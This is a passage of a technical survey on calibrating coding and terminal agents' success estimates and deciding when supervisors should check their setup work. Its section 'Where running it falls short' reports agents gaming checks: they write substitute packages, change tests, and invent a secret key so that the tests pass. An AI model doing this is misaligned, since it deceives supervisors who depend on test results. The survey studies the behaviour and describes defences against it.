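The Nvidia researchers suggest that failed runs taught their model about errors and recovery. But the unfiltered set was also three times as large as the filtered one, and the kind of task mattered. Training on one unfiltered part, with 124,366 runs, gave a success rate of only 6.2%, while training on another, with 139,841 runs, gave 12.4%. In *Terminal-Universe* (2026), a model trained only on successful runs did as well on easier tasks as one trained on all runs, and better on harder ones, with half the data.

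Cheng and colleagues came closer to separating the effect of failed runs from that of dataset size. Removing failed runs hurt their agents more than using a smaller dataset did, and training the agents to avoid what happened in failed runs made them worse still. They suggest that the failed runs covered harder tasks and contained more attempts at repair. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) reports experiments in which models were trained only on failed runs. A 32-billion-parameter model learned more from 2,500 failed runs by DeepSeek-V3.2 than from 8,100 successful runs by Claude Opus 4.6. An 8-billion-parameter model learned less, scoring 3.5% after training on the failed runs and 5.6% after training on Claude's successful ones. It scored 10.5% after training on successful DeepSeek runs, so the choice of teacher also mattered.

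*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) uses a model to filter runs for training and instructs it not to judge a run's usefulness by final success or failure alone.

All these experiments measured how often the trained agents succeeded, and none had the agents estimate their chances of success. More failures in the training data could make estimates more realistic, or could simply lower them all. To find out, researchers would have to train two copies of a model on the same tasks and the same number of runs, with failed runs in only one copy's training data. They would then compare the copies' estimates on both installs that work and installs that fail.

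### Experiments that would separate the causes

None of the evidence so far directly tests the training-text hypothesis. The most informative test would compare a base model, trained only to predict text, with the same model after post-training, the later stages that turn it into an assistant or agent. If the base model already overestimates how often installs work, fine-tuning and rewards can't be the original cause. An overestimate that appears only after post-training would mean that the training text isn't enough to cause it.

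OpenAI made a similar comparison for exam questions in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4. The base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and post-training made its calibration worse. This is evidence against pretraining text being a general source of overconfidence. The evidence is weaker for installs, because exam material usually includes the right answer, while a tutorial often leaves out what happened when the commands were run.

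Post-training does not always worsen overconfidence. Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B with extra training on terminal work, was less overconfident than the original, though mostly because it succeeded more often.

For installs, researchers could give the base and post-trained versions of a model the same session up to the moment a command runs, then compare the probability each gives to a normal result and to an error. This test suits base models because they can continue a log even though they may not answer questions sensibly. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) shows that base models can work with such material, although it measured ability rather than calibration. It tested ten base models on partly completed agent runs, and its best measure ranked them in nearly the same order as their post-trained versions ranked on Terminal-Bench 2.1, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

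Another test would be to show a model the same install command on the same described machine, once inside a tutorial and once inside a bug report, and ask for the probability that it works. If the model has learned a separate expectation for each kind of text, the two answers should differ widely. Existing results suggest that presentation matters. Models that Kuang and colleagues asked to look for errors in a README reported far too many, and reviewers that Kaddour and colleagues told to look for bugs gave lower estimates. In both cases, though, the researchers told the model what to look for, whereas this test would change only the surrounding text.

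Commands in real bug reports fail more often, so a well-calibrated model should lower its estimate when it sees one. A difference between the two answers would therefore not be a mistake in itself. The researchers would have to remove that clue, for example by telling the model that a coin toss decided which text surrounds the command, and then run the command on the described machine. If it works 60% of the time but the model estimates 90% in the tutorial and 40% in the bug report, the surrounding text is affecting the estimate when it shouldn't.

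## Correcting the estimates and deciding when to check an agent's work

Developers can correct an agent's estimates without knowing why they are too high. The simplest way is to use past results. If installs that the agent gave a 90% chance of working succeeded 60% of the time, developers can treat its next 90% estimate as 60%.

### Rescaling past scores

Platt scaling, which Kaddour and colleagues applied to GPT's reviews, fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters to past scores and outcomes. Isotonic regression instead fits a step function, with the only constraint that a higher score never gets a lower probability than a lower score. Suppose an agent rated 100 installs at 80%, of which 55 worked, and another 100 at 90%, of which 65 worked. Isotonic regression would correct 80% to 55% and 90% to 65%. If only 50 of the installs rated 90% had worked, it would merge the two groups and give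 both 52.5%.

Either method can greatly reduce calibration error. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) asked a model how confident it was in its answers to factual questions. Isotonic regression cut the expected calibration error from 0.618 to 0.029.

But a constant forecast at the base rate has a low calibration error too. The Brier skill score measures what the estimates add to it. With $\bar y$ as the base rate,

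$$\text{Brier skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier}}{\bar y\,(1-\bar y)}$$

A skill of 0 means the forecasts are no better than always giving the base rate, and 1 means they are perfect. In the earlier example of ten installs, the agent that gave 80% to five and 40% to the other five has a skill of 0.17. Gros and Devanbu (2025) mention 0.05 as a conventional minimum in other kinds of forecasting in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*.

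Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, rescaled the confidence scores of four open code models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their main confidence score was the average probability that a model gave to each token it wrote. They fitted the rescaling curves on 80% of the programs and tested them on the rest, rotating the groups so that every program was tested. CodeLlama solved 46% of the 378 short Python tasks in MBPP+, and Platt scaling improved its Brier score from 0.459 to 0.248. Always forecasting 46% would also score 0.248, so the skill over that constant forecast was about 0.001. The highest skill for any model and confidence score was 0.041.

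On BigCodeBench, a harder set, the same correction lowered CodeLlama's Brier score from 0.856 to 0.061. But the model solved only 6.5% of the tasks, so a constant forecast of 6.5% does just as well.

Rescaling can't do better because it keeps the scores in the same order, apart from creating ties. CodeLlama's scores were already poorly ordered before rescaling. None of the 10% of its BigCodeBench programs with the highest confidence worked. Rathnasuriya and Yang tried 23 uncertainty measures on two sets of tasks, and none had an AUROC above 0.70.

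These were small models writing single functions, and token probabilities differ from the estimates an agent states when asked. But Kaddour and colleagues' results for GPT support the same conclusion. A fitted curve can also go out of date. When developers trained OpenCoder to follow instructions, its average confidence in failing programs rose from 0.87 to 0.92, but its ability to tell them from working ones didn't clearly change. Users would need to refit the curve after a model update, or when they move from ordinary Python projects to research code that needs graphics drivers.

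### Evidence inside the model

To identify the attempts that will fail, a correction needs information that the original score lacks. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, looked for it in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Their best method overall was a probe, which works as follows:

1. Run the agent on tasks with known outcomes and save each session.
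2. At the end of every command the agent wrote, take the activations of the model's final layer. Leave out the command that submits the answer.
3. Average these over the session, which gives one long list of numbers per run.
4. Put the numbers on a common scale and compress them to 64 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which runs differ most.
5. Fit a logistic regression that predicts success from the 64 numbers, and turn its score into a probability with Platt scaling.

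The researchers tested the probe only on runs that they had kept out of every fitting step. On 200 tasks in Bash, a common command-line language, they compared it with three other predictors. One used the average token probability, another used the pattern of token probabilities over the session, and the third measured how much the activations changed from step to step. The table gives the AUROC of each:

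| Model (success rate) | Average token probability | Pattern of token probabilities | Change in activations | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B (33.5%) | 0.627 | 0.743 | 0.761 | 0.814 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (30.3%) | 0.510 | 0.575 | 0.629 | 0.704 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B (22.5%) | 0.482 | 0.698 | 0.727 | 0.650 |

For the 14B model, the probe improved both calibration and discrimination. Expected calibration error fell from 0.112 with average token probabilities to 0.070, and the Brier scores imply that skill rose from about 0.02 to 0.27. Both should be checked, because low calibration error doesn't guarantee good discrimination. DeepSeek's rescaled token probabilities had a calibration error of just 0.006 but ranked runs slightly worse than chance.

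The probe needs access to the model's activations, so model developers and people who run open models themselves can use it, but customers who reach a model through an API usually can't. It also needs a collection of runs with known outcomes. Because it averages over a session, in this form it helps decide whether to check finished work. The Bash tasks have at most ten turns and mostly involve managing files and processes. A probe might do worse at predicting install failures caused by something the session never revealed.

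People without access to the agent's activations can have a second model read its output. Gros and Devanbu put probes on a small model as it read code written by much larger models. The probes predicted which lines would need editing with a Brier skill of about 0.2. Grotov and Malykh (2026), in *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?*, applied a similar idea to agents. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on an agent's recorded sessions and used it to measure how surprising each token of the agent's reasoning and commands was. A logistic regression on these measurements predicted whether the next piece of code would run without an exception. Its AUROC on SWE-bench Verified was 0.77, compared with 0.57 for the agent's own stated confidence.

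Grotov and Malykh then blocked code that seemed likely to fail and asked the agent for a new plan. The share of executions that ended in an error fell from 21% to 15%, and the agent used 14% fewer tokens, but it solved only 44% of tasks instead of 49%. The filter stopped 72% of the code that would have failed and 14% of the code that would have worked. Of 100 pieces of code, it would therefore block about 15 that would have failed and 11 that would have worked. Blocking a command that would fail also has a drawback, because in setup work the agent often learns what the machine lacks from the error message.

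### Carrying uncertainty from one step to the next

An early mistake can undermine the steps that follow, as when an agent picks the wrong version of Node and the frontend fails seven steps later. A score based only on the latest command would miss that. In *Uncertainty-Aware Self-Correction for Coding Agents*, Almeida, Dasari and colleagues estimate uncertainty at each step, weight some kinds of action more heavily, and carry the result forward through the session. When confidence gets too low, the agent regenerates that step.

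In tests of this approach with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 on real programming tasks, success in a single attempt rose by up to 15.6 points, while runs took 1.2 to 3.0 times as long. Average uncertainty fell by 6% to 20%. Lower uncertainty doesn't prove that calibration improved, because an agent can become more confident without becoming more accurate.

There is also evidence against having models revise their code whenever they seem uncertain. Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026), in *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, had small models rewrite a function whenever a probe suggested that the model was uncertain. This lowered the success rate in five of six configurations, by 3 to 10 points. The probe often flagged code that was already correct, and the models replaced it with something worse. Rewriting until the tests passed raised success by 6 to 26 points on HumanEval, a set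 of short Python tasks. Some of that gain comes from the setup, since the tests used to decide when to stop rewriting were apparently the same ones used for scoring.

The two studies differ in almost everything, including model size and whether the agent could see the results of its actions. How an agent acts on its doubt probably matters a lot. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which uses uncertainty to trigger slower reflection, warns that a model reflecting without outside feedback may confidently validate its own errors. During an install, feedback is usually easy to get. An agent that is unsure whether PortAudio is installed can check with one command and learn more than it would from a second round of reasoning.

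### Learning from earlier failures

SetupX, the system by Zhou and colleagues, stores records of past setup problems. Each record contains the error messages that identify the problem, advice in plain language, commands that apply the fix, and counts of the fix's successes and failures. One record, for conflicts in the Python package manager Poetry, contains advice against working around the conflict with pip and lists 37 successes and 15 failures.

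When a setup step fails in SetupX, a retrieval agent summarises the situation and finds ten similar records, favouring fixes that have worked before. A language model then picks the best three. SetupX saves a snapshot of the container before trying a fix and restores it if the fix fails. It can also go back several snapshots when it finds that an earlier fix caused the problem. At the end, one agent looks for faults in the finished setup, and another runs commands to confirm or dismiss each reported fault.

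Zhou and colleagues tested this on 100 Python projects from *EnvBench*, after deleting every record that came from those projects. SetupX set up 92 of them, compared with 82 when it had no records and 73 for Claude Code. All three used the same language model, Qwen3.5-Plus. Replacing it with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about ten times as much and still gave 92. The quality of the records mattered more. When irrelevant records were added and no model chose among the search results, SetupX set up 81 projects, so its memory no longer helped. Each figure comes from one run per project, and the judges are language models from SetupX itself, so small differences are weak evidence.

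SetupX raises task success from 82% to 92%, but its evaluation includes no probability estimates. As with Tmax-9B, higher success alone can make an agent look better calibrated. With this gain, an agent that always forecasts 90% would go from 8 points overconfident to 2 points underconfident. SetupX uses the counts in its records only to rank fixes, but they could help with calibration more directly. For example, the Poetry fix worked in 71% of the cases with a clear result, and an agent could start from that figure when it estimates its chances.

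Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, change the training instead. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a terminal agent attempts a task, a test decides whether it succeeded, and training makes the commands from successful attempts more likely. The terminal's replies help the agent choose its next command, but the model gets no training in predicting them. When only a few attempts succeed, most of the recorded experience teaches it very little. ECHO adds a second term to the training loss:

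$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ECHO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{commands}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{replies}}$$

The second term is the cross-entropy of the terminal's output, which is lower when the model gave more probability to the text that appeared. The model can therefore learn from failed installs too. The weight $\lambda$ has to be small, and the researchers used 0.05. At 0.2, some training runs collapsed into sessions with predictable, useless output.

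Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, ECHO raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 2.70% to 5.17% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 5.17% to 10.79% for a 14-billion-parameter one. A third model, already trained on expert demonstrations, improved only from 7.64% to 7.87%. ECHO also made the models better at predicting replies in sessions recorded by another model. On tasks unlike those in its training, the 14-billion-parameter model's cross-entropy fell from 0.39 to 0.31 with ECHO but barely changed with ordinary reinforcement learning.

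ECHO improves both task success and the prediction of what a command returns. Its cross-entropy loss rewards honest probabilities, which is encouraging for calibration. But the loss is averaged over all the text on the screen, and most of that text, such as file names and progress messages, is unrelated to whether the command worked. Shrivastava and colleagues did not ask the models how likely they were to finish a task, so ECHO's effect on those estimates is unknown.

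### When a check is worth its cost

A supervisor who has an estimate still has to decide whether to check the setup. Let $p$ be the probability that the setup works, $L$ the time lost if it fails unnoticed, and $c$ the time a check takes. Assume for now that the check finds every failure and that repairs then take no time. Skipping the check costs $(1-p)L$ on average, and checking costs $c$. A check is worthwhile when

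$$(1-p)\,L > c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p < 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

Suppose an unnoticed failure wastes 60 minutes and a check takes 10. Checking saves time on average if the chance of success is below 83%. If the agent estimates a 90% chance, the expected loss without a check is 6 minutes, so the supervisor skips it. If the true chance is 60%, the expected loss is 24 minutes, and trusting the agent wastes 14 more minutes per setup on average than checking would.

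The rule also shows how much each kind of correction is worth. Take 100 setups, 60 of which work:

| Basis for the decision | Setups checked | Minutes spent checking | Minutes lost to unnoticed failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's stated 90% for every setup | 0 | 0 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| A rescaled 60% for every setup | 100 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Calibrated estimates, 90% for half and 30% for half | 50 | 500 | 300 | 800 |
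| Perfect knowledge of which setups fail | 40 | 400 | 0 | 400 |

Most of the time saved comes from knowing the base rate, so rescaling can be well worth doing even if its Brier skill is zero. A supervisor who counts how many past setups failed would reach the same decision without asking the agent. Better discrimination saves another 200 minutes in this example, and would save more if checks took longer.

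Real checks miss some failures, and repairs take time. If a check finds a share $d$ of the failures and each repair takes $r$ minutes, the condition becomes

$$(1-p)\,d\,(L-r) > c$$

With a true success rate of 60%, a check that finds half the failures saves an average of 12 minutes if repairs are instant, slightly more than the 10 minutes it takes to run. If each repair takes 15 minutes, the average saving falls to 9 minutes and the check isn't worth running. A supervisor would gain more from finding a stronger check than from running this one more often.

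### Checking a setup by running it

Asking the agent for an estimate is quick, but the agent answers from the same knowledge it used for the setup. An agent that never considered the PortAudio library will overlook it again when it estimates its chances. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers, who couldn't run the code, were far too optimistic about the patches they read. Running the program shows whether PortAudio is there, whatever the agent assumed.

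Exit codes and similar signals are a poor check on an agent's work, as *EnvBench* showed. Zhou and colleagues found that such signals gave three specialised setup tools success rates 23 to 52 points higher than their judging agents did. Running the tests works better. In *RepoLaunch* (2026), a separate agent accepts a build only if most tests pass, including those for the core functions. People then examined 100 accepted builds and found two incomplete.

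A thorough check of a setup has four parts.

**The environment can be rebuilt in a clean container.** The rebuild starts from a stated system image, fetches the project at the same revision and runs only the recorded setup script, so nothing left over from earlier repairs can help. A full rebuild after every small repair would be slow, so *BootstrapAgent* (2026) tests repairs in a running container and does a clean rebuild only for final acceptance. HerAgent, by Li and colleagues, divides the setup into blocks, such as system packages, the language version and project dependencies, and saves a snapshot after each block that passes its own test. If a later block fails because of an earlier choice, HerAgent returns to the snapshot before that choice and repeats only what follows. In DataHub's case, it would keep the system packages and redo everything from the Node installation onwards.

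One check is to **import the packages** from outside the project folder, using the same copy of Python that the project will use. In the invented sounddevice example, this would have bypassed the agent's stub and exposed the missing library.

One check is to run the tests, count how many ran, failed and were skipped, and compare those numbers with the project's own records. In the same example, the comparison would have revealed the six missing audio tests.

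Keeping the raw output (the exit codes, installed versions and full log) lets someone else confirm the result, which they couldn't do from the agent's summary. It also gives a supervisor the outcomes needed to rescale later estimates.

### Where running it falls short

Tests can pass on a setup that doesn't work, particularly when the agent can influence what they test. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) built four projects that each needed a package the agent had no legitimate way to get. One package was on a password-protected private server, and another came only from a vendor. The tests could pass only if the agent wrote a substitute or changed the tests. With SetupX and no rule against substitutes, the agent made the tests pass in all 16 runs. Both SetupX and Repo2Run mostly recorded such runs as successes.

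A prompt rule that forbade substitutes and told the agent to report the problem reduced this to 15 of 24 runs. Matter then built a simpler agent that combined a direct rule with a clear way to stop and report, and neither of the two models he tested cheated in any of 16 runs. The problem also occurred in a real project, the chatbot framework nonebot2. Matter added a test that depended on an unavailable secret key, and SetupX invented a key and changed the expected result to match.

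A clean rebuild removes a stub that the agent left in its working folder, but it doesn't help if the setup script creates the stub again. A supervisor should therefore also list every file that the agent or its script changed, including test files.

Some environments cannot be reproduced in a container, for example because the program needs a particular graphics processor, a licence server or a database on the company's network. A container can still test the rest of the setup, but the report should name the untested part. A rebuild can also fail because a server is briefly down, even though the original setup is fine.

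A rebuild can also cost more than it saves. If compiling a large program takes 50 minutes and an unnoticed failure costs 60, the rebuild pays off only when the chance of success is below 17%. Cheap checks can then do part of the work. Suppose 60% of setups work, and an import check passes on 99% of working setups and 50% of broken ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a setup works after a pass is

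$$\frac{0.60 \times 0.99}{0.60 \times 0.99 + 0.40 \times 0.50} \approx 75\%$$

If a short test then passes, and such tests pass on 95% of working setups and 30% of broken ones, the chance that the setup works rises to 90%. This assumes that the two checks err independently, which is optimistic because both could overlook the same missing library. If a rebuild takes 10 minutes and a broken setup would lose 60, the supervisor could now skip the rebuild.

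Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Control for Coding Agents*, automate this kind of reasoning for generated programs. Their controller starts from the model's past success rate, updates it after each quick test, and then decides whether to run the full tests, rewrite the program or give up. It uses past data to estimate how reliable each test is. Syntax checks were nearly useless on several benchmarks because current models rarely write invalid syntax, even in programs that don't work.

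Checking an irreversible command after it has run is too late. Rebuilding a container won't bring back a deleted database or withdraw a message the agent has sent. Before it acts, the agent has to test the command on a copy, make a backup or ask for permission. If none of these is possible, whether to run the command has to be decided from an estimate made in advance.

### When trying is cheap

Calibration arguably matters little for most installs. If `pip install` fails after 20 seconds with a clear message, an agent that expected success loses almost nothing, because agents are good at reading the message and trying something else. A more cautious agent might spend longer deliberating than the failed install would have taken.

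Papamarkou and colleagues' experiments support the objection where it applies. They compared ways of deciding when to run the full tests, using six models and nine benchmarks. When a full test cost less than about a tenth of what a working program was worth, testing everything was best and estimates added nothing. At moderate costs, running one cheap, informative test first was usually enough. Probability estimates helped when a full test cost about as much as a working program was worth, or more. Even then, the controller calculated them from test results and did not use what the model said about itself.

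The objection is weaker when failures are silent or nobody is watching. Suppose an agent prepares a machine for an overnight job, and a fault in the setup would waste all eight hours (480 minutes). If a check takes 10 minutes, skipping it makes sense only when the setup is more than 98% likely to work. An agent that states 99% would skip the check, expecting to lose about 5 minutes. If its true success rate is 90%, the expected loss is 48 minutes. Gemini 3 Pro's stated estimates were that high on average, so such a case is plausible. Even then, a fixed rule to check every setup before a long job would work without any estimate.

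Good estimates are harder to replace with trial and error when an attempt takes a long time. Suppose a build takes 180 minutes on a rented machine and saves 240 minutes of later work if it succeeds. Starting it is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 75%. The agent's estimate of 90% implies an expected gain of 36 minutes, but if the true chance is 60%, the expected result is a loss of 36 minutes. No quick trial can show whether the build will succeed, and checking afterwards doesn't recover the three hours.

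Agents may also make better decisions if they have probability estimates to work from. Ding and colleagues had agents read data files whose format they didn't know. An agent could test its assumptions about the format or just run its code, and each step reduced its reward. Reinforcement learning alone did not teach the agents to choose well. They did better when a small separate model used the file name to estimate the probability of each format and gave them the estimates, although its best guesses were right only 67% of the time. A log of past installs could provide similar estimates for setup work. If 30% of the target machines in the log have PortAudio, an agent has good reason to check for the library before it imports sounddevice.
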